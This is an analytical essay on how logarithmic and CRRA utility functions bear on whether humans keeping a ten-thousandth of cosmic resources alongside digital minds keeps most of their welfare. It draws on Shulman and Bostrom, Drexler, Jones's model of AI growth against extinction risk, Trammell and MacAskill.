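A third possibility is that welfare is logarithmic in each year's power and adds up across years. If people could also spend their stock as slowly as they liked, someone with a baseline of 100 W would get the most total welfare by using about 272 W, or 2.718 times the baseline. A total utilitarian stops adding people at that level for the same reason. A larger stock would then give them more years at 272 W instead of higher welfare in each year. Someone with a ten-thousandth of the stock would live a ten-thousandth as long and have a ten-thousandth of the total welfare, even though welfare within each year is still logarithmic.

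## When does the baseline reverse the verdict on what humans give up?

Suppose everyone gets an equal part of the whole endowment, and let D be the number of welfare units between that level and the baseline. Under policy A, where humans receive everything, each person has D units. Under policy C, where they receive a ten-thousandth, each has D − 4. The share kept is therefore

(D − 4)/D = 1 − 4/D.

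This is 90% when D is 40 and higher only when D is larger. On the logarithmic reading, Shulman and Bostrom's "90+%" therefore means that the whole is at least 40 factors of ten above the zero point. The table applies this test to several endowments and zero points, again with everything shared among 8 billion people.

| What there is to divide | Where welfare is zero | D | Share kept with a ten-thousandth |
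|---|---|---|---|
| Energy stored in all reachable stars | One lifetime's metabolism | 46 | 91% |
| All reachable starlight | Metabolism, 100 W each | 34.7 | 88.5% |
| All reachable starlight | Affluence, 10,000 W each | 32.7 | 87.8% |
| All reachable starlight | A millionth of the whole | 6 | 33% |
| All reachable starlight | A ten-thousandth of the whole | 4 | 0% |
| The Sun's output | Metabolism, 100 W each | 14.7 | 73% |
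| Affluence for everyone, 10,000 W each | Metabolism, 100 W each | 2 | −100% |

If all reachable starlight is divided and welfare is zero at bare metabolism, humans keep 88.5% of their welfare, 1.5 points short of 90%. They would reach 90% with about a three-thousandth of the starlight instead of a ten-thousandth, or if welfare were zero at half a milliwatt per person. Counting the stars' energy as a stock puts them slightly above 90%. Shulman and Bostrom only said that C "may" be this good, so a 1.5-point shortfall is not a serious objection. For an endowment of this size and a zero point anywhere near ordinary human life, logarithmic welfare roughly supports their claim.

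The bottom row shows how much the claim depends on growth. If everyone could have American levels of energy and no more, a ten-thousandth would be 1 W per person, a hundredth of what a body needs. People would be two units below zero instead of two above it. For C to provide 100 W each, the whole has to be at least a million watts per person, a little under 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. For C to be worth half as much as A, the whole has to be 10 billion watts per person, about a five-millionth of the Sun's output. A small share therefore reaches most of its value long before anyone leaves the solar system.

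The same formula works for other shares if we replace 4 with the number of tenfold steps between the share and the whole. If the whole is all reachable starlight and zero is 100 W, people who held only the Milky Way, about a billionth of the whole, would keep 74%. If each person held a quadrillionth of everything, the smallest individual share that Bostrom and Shulman considered, people would keep 85%. If people held 10% of everything, which Bostrom and Shulman also suggested, they would keep 97%.

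### Percentages and differences

Moving the zero from subsistence to affluence lowers the share of welfare kept by less than one percentage point when the whole is all reachable starlight, and by about four points when it is the Sun. Each tenfold rise in the baseline removes one unit from D, which hardly matters when D is 34.7 but matters a great deal when the zero is close to the share in question. If the zero is a millionth of the whole, another tenfold rise lowers the share of welfare kept from 33% to 20%.

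People who disagree about whether zero is death, a neutral life or present affluence can therefore agree about C, provided the endowment is cosmic. They might still disagree about whether 88% is a good outcome. The missing 12% is four welfare units, twice the gain from subsistence to affluence. In Jones's calibration, the average American is 2.6 units above death, so on the same logarithmic scale each person under C would lose more welfare per year, compared with A, than an average American loses by not being alive that year.

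Whether the percentage or the difference matters depends on what humans would have to give up to get A instead of C. A person who maximises expected logarithmic welfare would accept fifty years in which everyone lived at subsistence instead of in affluence. Each person would lose 100 unit-years, which the extra four units a year under A would make up in 25 years. The same person would refuse a 12% risk of extinction, because the expected loss would be 12% of everything they would have under A, or 30.7 units a year, in exchange for a gain of four.

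### Who would put zero so high?

The verdict reverses when the zero is set at a millionth of the whole. If the whole is all reachable starlight, a millionth is the output of about 13,000 Suns for each person. Nobody thinks a life on less than this is barely worth living, so anyone who defends such a zero must mean something else by it.

One possible baseline is a fair share. If humans are entitled to some large part of the universe, it is natural to treat anything less as a loss. *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, discussed below, sets such a threshold. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason why the entitlement might be large. Humanity is currently the only known claimant to the reachable galaxies, and it creates a rival by building AIs that can take them. The essay suggests that people could wait as long as 1,000 years before building such AIs and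 still end up with far more than a sliver. A delay of 1,000 years would put almost no galaxies out of reach, since about a fifth would remain reachable even after ten billion years.

If humans could get most of the endowment by waiting, they would have good reason to reject C, because that much is better than a ten-thousandth of the endowment wherever the zero point is set. A high zero point adds only the claim that C is bad, and not only worse than waiting, which is hard to believe of a life with the output of a million Suns.

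Fairness also doesn't reliably give a high zero. If digital minds outnumbered humans by about 10,000 to one, an equal division among all minds would give humans a ten-thousandth of everything. Policy C would then be exactly fair, and with more digital minds it would be generous. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an equal basic income could even fall below human subsistence if digital minds reproduced freely. Dividing resources by bargaining power instead would favour humans as long as they are in charge but could leave them with nothing afterwards. Shulman and Bostrom worry that such theories come close to "might makes right".

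People might instead judge their lives by comparison with others. If welfare is the logarithm of the ratio of a person's resources to the average, the zero point rises as others get richer, and humans under C could feel poor next to minds that control clusters of galaxies. But under A, where humans own everything and share it equally, each person has the average and so a welfare of zero. The percentage of welfare that humans keep under C is then undefined, because calculating it means dividing by their welfare under A.

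Drexler concedes that people care about relative status, but thinks large inequalities are compatible with high living standards for everyone. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he imagines billionaires who build starships while the world's poor have only orbital spacecraft. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that only oligarchs will have a good time after an AI boom. It says that "you'll be fine" even if oligarchs capture the gains, and that the worst case is having a terraformed world of your own.

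This seems right, but someone could be fine while keeping much less than 90%. A Moon-sized world at Earth's distance from a Sun-like star would receive around 10¹⁶ W. Its owner would be 14 units above metabolism, or about 40% of the way to an equal share of all reachable starlight.

The main problem with a high zero is that it puts every life to date far below zero. With zero at a millionth of the whole, a person who lives on 10,000 W today has a welfare of −26.7. A total utilitarian who used this scale would conclude that each of these lives had made the world worse. A defender can reply that the number measures how far people fall short of what they were owed, not whether their lives are worth living. That reply is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that humans under C would have only 33% of the *welfare* they could have had.

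### Drexler's thousandfold expansion

Drexler avoids this problem by measuring gains from where people are now. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, two parties begin with half of all resources each, and the total then grows. He asks how much a party gains by taking 90% of the new total instead of 50%. His diagrams use logarithmic utility to compare 50% growth with a thousandfold expansion. The welfare gains follow from his assumptions, and the table adds a fivefold expansion.

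| Growth in the total | Gain from settling for 50% | Gain from taking 90% | First gain as a share of the second | Change for a party left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.18 | 0.43 | 41% | −0.52 |
| 5 times | 0.70 | 0.95 | 73% | 0 |
| 1,000 times | 3.00 | 3.26 | 92% | +2.30 |

After a modest expansion of resources, a party that settles for half gets 41% of the welfare gain it would have got by taking 90%. After a thousandfold expansion, it gets 92%. Once resources have grown more than fivefold, even a party left with the other 10% has more than it started with. Drexler concludes that the prospect of great abundance makes greed less attractive, and that the parties should concentrate on securing a reasonable share.

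Yet taking 90% instead of an equal split gains the greedy party the same 0.26 units in every row, because 90% is always 1.8 times 50%. The percentages rise because the shared gain grows, and a different starting point would change them. A party willing to sacrifice a year's comfort to move from 50% to 90% of a small total should be just as willing to do so for a vast one.

Drexler's argument works better when greed is risky. Suppose an attempt to take 90% either succeeds or leaves the aggressor with its original holding. After growth of 50%, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 41%. After a thousandfold expansion, the chance must be above 92%, because failure now forfeits three units of peaceful gain. Drexler argues in the 2018 talk that the expected gain from trying to grab everything turns negative once one allows for the conflict it would provoke.

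The effect is weaker if a failed grab means death. He mentions global destruction as one possible cost of conflict. Suppose both parties live in present affluence and death is two units below it. The attempt then needs a 90% chance of success after the modest expansion and 95% after the thousandfold one. Most of the deterrence would come from the danger of dying, which existed before the expansion, and abundance would add little.

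In a footnote, Drexler says that the logarithm misses something about how people see such choices. He compares someone who earns $100,000 a year and might double it with the same person choosing between $100 million and $200 million. Each doubling adds 0.30 units on the logarithmic scale, but he thinks most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling a windfall that had already changed their lives. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on the situation a person views it from, and that his argument requires people to face the whole expansion as a single decision.

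The arithmetic supports his worry about smaller steps. If two equal parties had to divide the gains afresh at every doubling, a party that settled for half would get 0.30 of a possible 0.56 units each time, or 54%. At the tenth doubling they would face nearly the same temptation as after ordinary growth, even though their combined resources would have grown by a factor of 1,024.

The footnote may mean that people judge every outcome as a gain or loss relative to their current circumstances, so their judgements will change when those circumstances do. It may instead mean that a doubling is worth less to very rich people, so the logarithm is the wrong curve for them. Drexler favours the first reading, which is about perspective, but his example fits both. Either way, he needs more than the logarithm to show that abundance weakens greed, except where greed puts the abundance itself at risk.

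### Betting a million Suns against death

The share of welfare kept is also the chance of A that a person would consider as good as a guaranteed C, if losing meant ending up at the zero point. Suppose living on 100 W is no better or worse than death, A is all reachable starlight, and C is a ten-thousandth of it. A guaranteed C is then as good as an 88.5% chance of A with an 11.5% chance of death.

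Many people who already had the output of more than a million Suns would refuse even a 1% risk of death to try for ten thousand times as much, since it's hard to see what they would do with the extra. A person with logarithmic welfare would refuse only if D exceeded 400, which would make death equivalent to less than 5 × 10⁻³⁶⁴ watts. That figure is as useless for describing death as the earlier 10⁻⁸³ dollars.

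People who would refuse such a bet think that C is worth more than 99% of A. Their caution supports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion but counts against the formula. The formula has even stranger implications for people alive today. With death at 100 W, present affluence is worth two units and C is worth 30.7. Someone who maximised expected welfare would give up a secure affluent life for a 7% chance of C and a 93% chance of death. For them to accept at most a 10% risk, death would have to be about 258 units below present affluence. Hardly anyone would take a 93% risk of death for any number of Suns, and no sensible baseline makes the formula consistent with that reluctance.

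This matters for the compromise that Shulman and Bostrom propose, in which humans accept a lower chance of A in exchange for a lower chance of B, where they receive nothing. If B means death, again set at 100 W, each percentage point moved from A to C lowers humans' expected welfare by 0.04 units, and each point moved from B to C raises it by about 0.31. Humans should therefore be willing to give up as many as 7.7 points of A to remove one point of B. If the Sun were the whole endowment, the limit would be 2.7 points.

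A one-for-one exchange is good for humans whenever D is more than 8. For all reachable starlight, D would fall below 8 only if B left each person with more than the output of about 130 Suns, but B leaves them with nothing. The compromise is therefore attractive whether C keeps 73% or 91% of the value of A, as long as death is much worse than C. Anyone who thinks even 88.5% is too low for a life with a million Suns has still more reason to accept it.

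### Adding a constant inside the logarithm

The shifted logarithm, log(1 + x/k), doesn't require deciding how many watts are equivalent to death, but the result depends heavily on k. In the table, x is an equal share of the starlight.

| Value of k | k per person | Share kept with a ten-thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | 100 W | 88.5% |
| A ten-thousandth of the whole | 1.3 million Suns | 7.5% |
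| The whole | 13 billion Suns | 0.014% |

When k is 100 W, the result is the same as for the plain logarithm with a baseline of 100 W. When k equals the ten-thousandth share, people under C have log 2, or 0.30 units, and people under A have log 10,001, almost exactly 4. The plain logarithm with its baseline at that share gave 0%, so the two functions now give different results. When k equals the whole, welfare is nearly proportional to resources over the full range, and a ten-thousandth of the resources is worth little more than a ten-thousandth of the value.

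The constant k marks roughly where diminishing returns set in. Choosing the bottom row means believing that people keep finding equally good uses for each additional galaxy until they own a large part of everything. The share kept falls below half once k exceeds about 130 Suns per person, the same threshold as before.

A k on a cosmic scale is inconsistent with surveys of income and happiness. With k at 1.3 million Suns per person, a dollar would be worth as much to a billionaire as to someone on $1,000 a year. A person could believe that ordinary comforts have steeply diminishing returns while some more exotic good does not, but they would need a separate term for each, because a single shifted logarithm with a huge k treats food and shelter the same way as galaxies.

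### A millionth of the universe, or none of it

Published judgements about such outcomes are scarce and informal. In the prediction market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders bet on what the reason would be if AI turned out well. To count as okay, an outcome must achieve at least 20% of the maximum attainable "cosmopolitan value", and existing humans must not die or suffer some other awful fate.

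If value were individual logarithmic welfare with zero at 100 W, the 20% would be easy to reach. It would take 6.9 units, or about 870 million watts per person, which in total is one 55-millionth of the Sun's output. The threshold is hard to reach only if value rises much more nearly in proportion to resources, as it might for someone who cares how many happy minds the universe contains.

In an online discussion of this definition, one writer asked why 20% should be okay but 0.00002% should not, since the smaller figure would probably feel great. If it is a share of resources, 0.00002% is about 800 of Armstrong and Sandberg's 4 billion galaxies, and it has 81% of the welfare of the whole on the logarithmic measure. Someone replied that both outcomes feel like infinity from here, but predicted that people who had received the smaller share would feel the difference. They asked the writer to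 imagine learning that their life could have been a million times better, but someone had decided that it was good enough.

That question assumes its answer. With logarithmic welfare, a million times the resources would raise these people's welfare from 28 units to 34, so their lives could have been about a fifth better. The prediction that feelings would change on arrival is more interesting and resembles Drexler's point about perspective. People living in 800 galaxies might come to treat them as ordinary and judge everything against that baseline. But they would presumably also stop counting survival as a gain, and it's not obvious that people deciding today should defer to that judgment.

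Others in the discussion used humanity's current danger as the baseline. One compared the situation to playing Russian roulette while holding a lottery ticket, where staying alive without winning the lottery is a perfectly acceptable result. Another thought it misleading to warn of bad outcomes from AI if these include hundreds of galaxies full of flourishing humans.

The most precise judgement came from a writer who felt that the gap between extinction and a millionth of the reachable universe was larger than the gap between a millionth and a fifth. The writer added that it was much larger than one would expect if each further bit of the universe were worth the same, but not infinitely larger. If value were proportional to resources, the second gap would be about 200,000 times the first. If value is logarithmic in resources and death is set at 100 W, the first gap is 28.7 units and the second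 is 5.3, so the first is more than five times the second.

The writer's intuition matches logarithmic utility for almost any choice of zero point. The gaps become equal only if extinction is as good as giving every person about a fifteenth of the Sun's output. One person's intuition, offered as subjective, is weak evidence for a utility function, but it does show that someone can reject both the infinite loss at zero and strict proportionality without calculating anything.

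AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay on the influence of utilitarians in AI companies, objects that the 99.99% division would give the AIs the cosmos and leave humans in a terrarium. This greatly understates what people would have, since the terrarium would contain hundreds of thousands of galaxies. The objection has more force as a complaint about rank, because humans would live at the edge of a civilisation run by and for other minds, and energy per person does not measure rank.

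The essay also argues that utilitarians who reserve a sliver for humans still put the AIs' interests first, and predicts that they would choose the AIs if they couldn't have both. That prediction is correct for total utilitarians. Leaving humans a ten-thousandth of the resources reduces the attainable value by at most a ten-thousandth, and someone who counts only total value would withdraw the offer if honouring it put more than that at risk. Humans may find C nearly as good as A, but this gives a utilitarian on the other side no reason to keep the bargain when doing so would sacrifice more value.

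Another objection is that nobody can control outcomes so precisely, and that an attempt to reach C could end in extinction. Shulman and Bostrom also see this difficulty, and think it is easier to describe a future that suits both sides than to ensure that neither later tramples on the other. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement.

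If death is again set at 100 W and the whole is all reachable starlight, a 10% chance that C collapses into extinction lowers its value from 88.5% of A to about 80%. Raising the human share from a ten-thousandth to a tenth would add three units, from 30.7 to 33.7. That gain would justify at most a 9% additional risk of extinction, and less for anyone more risk-averse than logarithmic welfare implies. Humans in such a negotiation would usually do better to use their bargaining power to make a small share safe than to make it a thousand times larger.

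## Does the answer survive if utility is not logarithmic at cosmic scale?

Under the logarithm, people living in affluence today should accept a 93% risk of death for a ten-thousandth of the reachable starlight. Hardly anyone would, so perhaps welfare levels off faster than the logarithm does. Economists often model this with constant relative risk aversion, a family of curves that includes the logarithm. One number, γ (gamma), sets the relative risk aversion, which is the same at every level of consumption c:

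u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + ln c if γ is 1

The constant ū determines where zero falls. The parameter γ determines how much of your income you would risk losing for an even chance of doubling it. You would risk up to half if γ is 1, up to a third if it is 2, and up to about a quarter if it is 3.

When γ is above 1, the term after ū is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption rises, so utility approaches an upper bound of ū. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound.

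Jones sets death at zero and values a year of American life at six times a year's consumption. If average American consumption is 1, an average American has a utility of 6 whatever the value of γ. One welfare unit is 2.303 points on this scale. If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, so the ceiling is 7 and the average American already has 86% of the maximum. Ten times as much consumption would raise utility to 6.9, and infinite consumption would add only another 0.1.

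Under logarithmic utility, by contrast, the same American is 2.6 welfare units above death and 32.7 below someone with an equal share of all reachable starlight, so the American has about 7% of that person's welfare. The table compares other values of γ, assuming that consumption rises in proportion to the energy each person controls.

| γ | Ceiling | Present American life as a share of the whole | Share kept with a ten-thousandth |
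|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | almost 0% | 1% |
| 0.9 | none | 0.03% | 40% |
| 1 | none | 7% | 89% |
| 1.01 | 106 | 10% | 92% |
| 1.1 | 16 | 38% | 99.95% |
| 2 | 7 | 86% | practically 100% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 92% | practically 100% |

If γ is 2, a ten-thousandth of the resources is worth less than the whole by only about three parts in 10³⁰. Shulman and Bostrom's "90+%" is far too low if γ is even slightly above 1, and much too high if γ is slightly below 1. The result changes fastest when γ is near 1, the logarithmic case, so the logarithmic answer of 89% holds only if γ stays almost exactly 1 up to cosmic scale.

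A ceiling also makes the choice of zero point much less important. With a γ of 2, valuing a year of life at three times consumption puts present welfare at 75% of the maximum, and valuing it at twelve times consumption puts it at 92%. The choice changes how far welfare can still rise, but it does not noticeably affect the comparison between a ten-thousandth of the resources and all of them, because both are practically at the ceiling.

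The advice about gambles becomes more believable too. An average American should accept at most a one-in-seven risk of death for a share of the universe if γ is 2, and at most one in thirteen if γ is 3. Humans should also be willing to give up any chance of owning everything to reduce the chance of getting nothing even slightly. But if γ is 2, C is only a sixth better than an average American life, so they have little reason to risk their present lives for it.

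### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Jones uses these curves to ask how long society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In his simple model, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount for ever. If g is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and T the number of years of use, a planner chooses T to maximise

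e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).

The first factor is the chance of survival, and the second is a survivor's welfare. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they scale the gains and losses equally.

Another year of use gains about g × c × u′(c) in welfare, where u′(c) is marginal utility, and loses δ × u(c) through the risk of extinction. The planner stops when the two are equal:

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

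The left side is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption, and it starts at 6. The right side is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten times consumption. With log utility, the left side is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. With γ = 2, it is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
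|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the present | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times the present | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times the present | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the right side of the condition falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever the value of γ.

The zero point therefore determines whether a planner runs the AI at all, and γ determines for how long. If a year of life were worth only three times consumption, a planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 20 years even at a 2% yearly risk. If it were worth twelve times consumption, no planner with a γ of 1 or more would start, even at a 1% yearly risk. Jones describes his two risk figures as "completely made up" and uses them to show how much the answer can change.

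A higher γ can make poorer people less cautious, because steeper diminishing returns make extra consumption more valuable to them, though less valuable to the rich. With logarithmic utility, someone who consumes half as much as the average American and again faces a 2% yearly risk would not run the AI at all, because a year of life is worth 5.3 times their consumption. With a γ of 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 times their consumption, and they would run the AI for more than five years.

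The model also overstates the case for running the AI, because it includes no growth without the AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online essay on Jones's paper, adds 2% annual growth after the AI is switched off and spreads the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

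In a richer version of his model, Jones considers a single decision to adopt AI permanently, with all the extinction risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner would accept.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
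|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and most people would probably agree. With a γ of 2, infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does, because both bring people close to the same upper limit on utility.

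Longer lives have a much larger effect because the ceiling limits welfare in each year but not the number of years. Some of the effect comes from population growth, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. But in a separate example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, he finds that doubling lifespans would justify up to a 50% risk of extinction.

The ceiling makes C nearly as good as A only if extra resources mainly improve the years people have, rather than add more years. Suppose people could turn resources into additional years of life without limit, and each year counted equally. Someone with a γ of 2 would then get the most total welfare by consuming about two sevenths of what an average American consumes today, each year until the stock ran out. A ten-thousandth of the stock would provide only a ten-thousandth of the welfare, as with the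 logarithm.

### What surveys and financial choices show about γ

Surveys of life satisfaction suggest that γ is close to 1. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, tested the claim that money stops mattering once people have met their basic needs. They compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within them, using several datasets and definitions of basic needs. Reported well-being rose approximately in line with the logarithm of income, and the relationship did not weaken as incomes rose. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found a similar pattern in 2021 when he asked roughly 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments. Their well-being rose as steeply with the logarithm of income above $80,000 a year as below it.

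With a γ of 2, each doubling of income would add half as much welfare as the one before. Going from $20,000 to $40,000 would add one point on Jones's scale, going from $40,000 to $80,000 would add half a point, and going from $80,000 to $160,000 would add a quarter. This is hard to reconcile with the surveys if satisfaction scores measure welfare accurately.

But incomes from $500 to $500,000 a year span only three factors of ten, while present affluence and the whole are nearly 33 factors of ten apart. A given percentage rise in income would add about 30% less welfare at the top of that income range than at the bottom if γ were 1.05, and about 40% more if γ were 0.95. Differences of this size might be hard to see in survey data, where many other things vary with income. Yet the share kept under C would be 99% if γ were 1.05 and 62% if it were 0.95.

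The survey scale is a further obstacle because it stops at 10. Suppose a person on $40,000 a year rates their life at 7, and each tenfold rise in income adds two points. They would reach 10 at about $1.3 million a year, and an equal share of the universe would put them at 72. Either satisfaction must level off or people must change what they mean by a 10, and survey answers alone don't easily show which.

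How people invest suggests a higher γ. Trammell explains in *New Products and Long Term Welfare* that investors buy bonds although they expect stocks to earn much more. To justify giving up so much return for safety, their marginal utility would have to fall very steeply as they got richer. Economists call this the equity premium puzzle, because the same people also save as if γ were low. They expect to be richer later, yet still save at a modest rate of interest, which makes sense only if an extra dollar will remain valuable to them.

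Estimates of the value of a statistical life give mixed evidence about γ. Under Jones's calibration, each 1% rise in consumption raises the value of a year of life by about 1.2% if utility is logarithmic, and by about 2.2% if γ is 2. Trammell reports that Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn's estimates for young American men imply a rise of more than 1%, which is compatible with a γ above 1. But a 2003 review by Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy found a rise of only 0.5% to 0.6%. Taken literally, this would put γ at around 0.4, and a ten-thousandth of everything would then be worth less than 1% of the whole.

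One fixed γ probably doesn't explain all of these choices. Trammell considers several reasons why people might be risk-averse today and still save. They may expect to develop expensive habits, or to compare themselves with neighbours who are also getting richer. He is most interested in the possibility that there will be new things to buy.

### Can new goods raise the ceiling?

Trammell imagines a medieval society he calls the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists might find that welfare approaches a ceiling as people get more horses. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than a middle-class member of that society could be with any number of horses. (He compares middle-class people in both to set aside the pleasure of having more horses than one's neighbours.) If he is right, the ceiling those economists found applies only to the welfare that horses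 can provide.

Economists usually treat new products as a reason to correct their measures of inflation. They ask how much extra income would compensate someone for not having the product, and count its arrival as a rise in real consumption. Trammell objects that sometimes no amount of income would be enough. A loaf of bread twice the usual size is equivalent to two old loaves, but no quantity of horses does what a smartphone does.

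In his model, people spread their consumption C evenly over n different goods. If γ is 2, each good adds 1 − 1/x to welfare, where x is the amount consumed of it, and total welfare is

n × (1 − n/C).

With a fixed number n of goods, welfare can never exceed n. If the number of goods and total consumption both double, welfare doubles. Economic growth that keeps adding new goods could therefore raise welfare without limit, even though people quickly tire of more of the same good. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell claims that models without new products understate the benefits of growth.

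The model also explains why people might save so much. They have little use for extra money now, but expect to have more use for it when there are new goods to buy. Trammell claims only that the model predicts the difference between how people save and how they treat risk, not that it is probably the main explanation for the puzzle.

New goods give people more to do with a large share of the universe, but they can also make a small share more valuable, because an invention doesn't get used up when more people use it. If humans under C could have the same kinds of goods as under A, the ceiling would rise by the same amount in both cases. Suppose the whole endowment would give each person 100,000 units of every good, so that a ten-thousandth would give them 10. Trammell's formula then puts C at 90% of A. If the whole would give them a million units of each good, C would be at 99%.

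C is worth much less than A only if goods become so varied that a ten-thousandth of the universe can't provide much of each, or if the best new goods each need a galaxy to produce. In the first case, with 20,000 units of each good under A and 2 under C, C keeps 50% of A's value. In the second case, humans under C could never have, for example, a mind that requires more matter than they own, even if somebody gave them the design.

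Trammell points out that new goods might also raise the value of an extra dollar proportionally more than they raise the value of being alive. The value of a statistical life would then fall, and people in Jones's model would accept more risk for further growth. So a γ estimated from today's risks may not predict what richer people would choose.

### A ceiling within the solar system

Evidence about ordinary incomes can't show whether galaxies improve anyone's life, so people who think utility has a ceiling often rely on imagined choices. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online discussion hosted by Toby Tremlett in 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a future society confined to the solar system. It lasts for about five billion years and has a very large and very happy population, complete scientific knowledge and no war. Since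 humanity could affect around 10²² stars, a civilisation using them all could be more than 10²² times as large.

If value were proportional to size, a one in 10²² chance of an ideal society around every star, with extinction otherwise, would be better than the smaller society for certain. MacAskill thinks this "seems wild". He is also uncomfortable with a 10% chance of a society 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction, so he isn't objecting only to tiny probabilities.

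The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied that value might level off only far above anything humanity has today. MacAskill answered that people who believe in a ceiling probably do so because of common sense, which would imply a ceiling that is low on a cosmic scale. He thought the society in the solar system would already be more than halfway to that ceiling.

That is less than 90%, but humans under C would have hundreds of thousands of galaxies. If one solar system achieves half of everything possible, a ten-thousandth of the universe could well achieve nearly all of it. MacAskill made an exception for technology that could extend life indefinitely, if people's welfare is proportional to the number of happy years they live. He also said that views on which value levels off have serious problems of their own, and that he wasn't excited about any positive view.

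Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses a more extreme gamble to support the intuition. According to the paper, no possible future is good enough to justify giving up a similar utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This is persuasive, but refusing the gamble implies only that the utopia has more than a thousandth of the value of the best future. Showing that it has more than 90% of that value would require refusing a gamble with a 90% chance of the best future and a 10% chance of extinction.

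Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* is more sceptical about low ceilings. Suppose there is a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, most of which lies beyond human reach and may contain many other civilisations. Whatever humanity does changes the total by a tiny proportion, and a short piece of any smooth curve is almost straight. The value humanity adds would therefore be nearly proportional to the resources it uses, despite the ceiling. To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere.

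This is a serious problem for a theory of what is best for the universe, but a much smaller one for an individual, because distant civilisations do not affect how much a person's own life could improve. Shulman and Bostrom's claim is about an ordinary human perspective, so a ceiling on each person's welfare would be enough to support it.

Two other arguments in the essay apply more directly to individuals. First, people often think one more thing would make their lives almost perfect, then get it and want something else. An imagined utopia may seem close to the ceiling for the same reason. Second, some people report experiences far better than ordinary life. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed all the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a survey the essay cites, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice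 as intense as their second most intense.

These reports are some evidence that the ceiling in Jones's calibration is too low, although Forethought doubts that Russell would really have made the trade, and intensity is not the same as welfare. With a γ of 2, no life could be more than 17% better per year than an average American's. If ordinary brains can already have experiences much better than that, the ceiling would have to be higher, and minds with more resources might have better experiences still.

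### One good that never loses its value

Even if most of what people want has a ceiling, a small share may still be much worse than the whole, because people may also want things whose returns never fall. Forethought's example is simulations of themselves. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds moral projects, the longest possible life and a collection of galaxies. As people got richer, they would spend more and more of their wealth on such things.

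At cosmic scale, even an extremely weak wish of this kind would dominate. Suppose we add a term equal to 10⁻³⁰ times consumption to Jones's curve with a γ of 2. For an average American today, this adds 10⁻³⁰ to a utility of 6, which nobody could detect. With an equal share of all reachable starlight, it adds 500 to a utility of 7. With a ten-thousandth of that share, it adds only 0.05, so a person would keep just 1.4% of the full share's utility, compared with practically 100% without the added term.

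No survey of income or study of wages could rule out such a term. The best evidence against it is that people refuse extreme gambles. Someone whose welfare included it should accept a 98.8% risk of death for an equal share of the universe. People who would refuse that gamble have a reason to think their own welfare levels off, if they can imagine well enough what they would be giving up.
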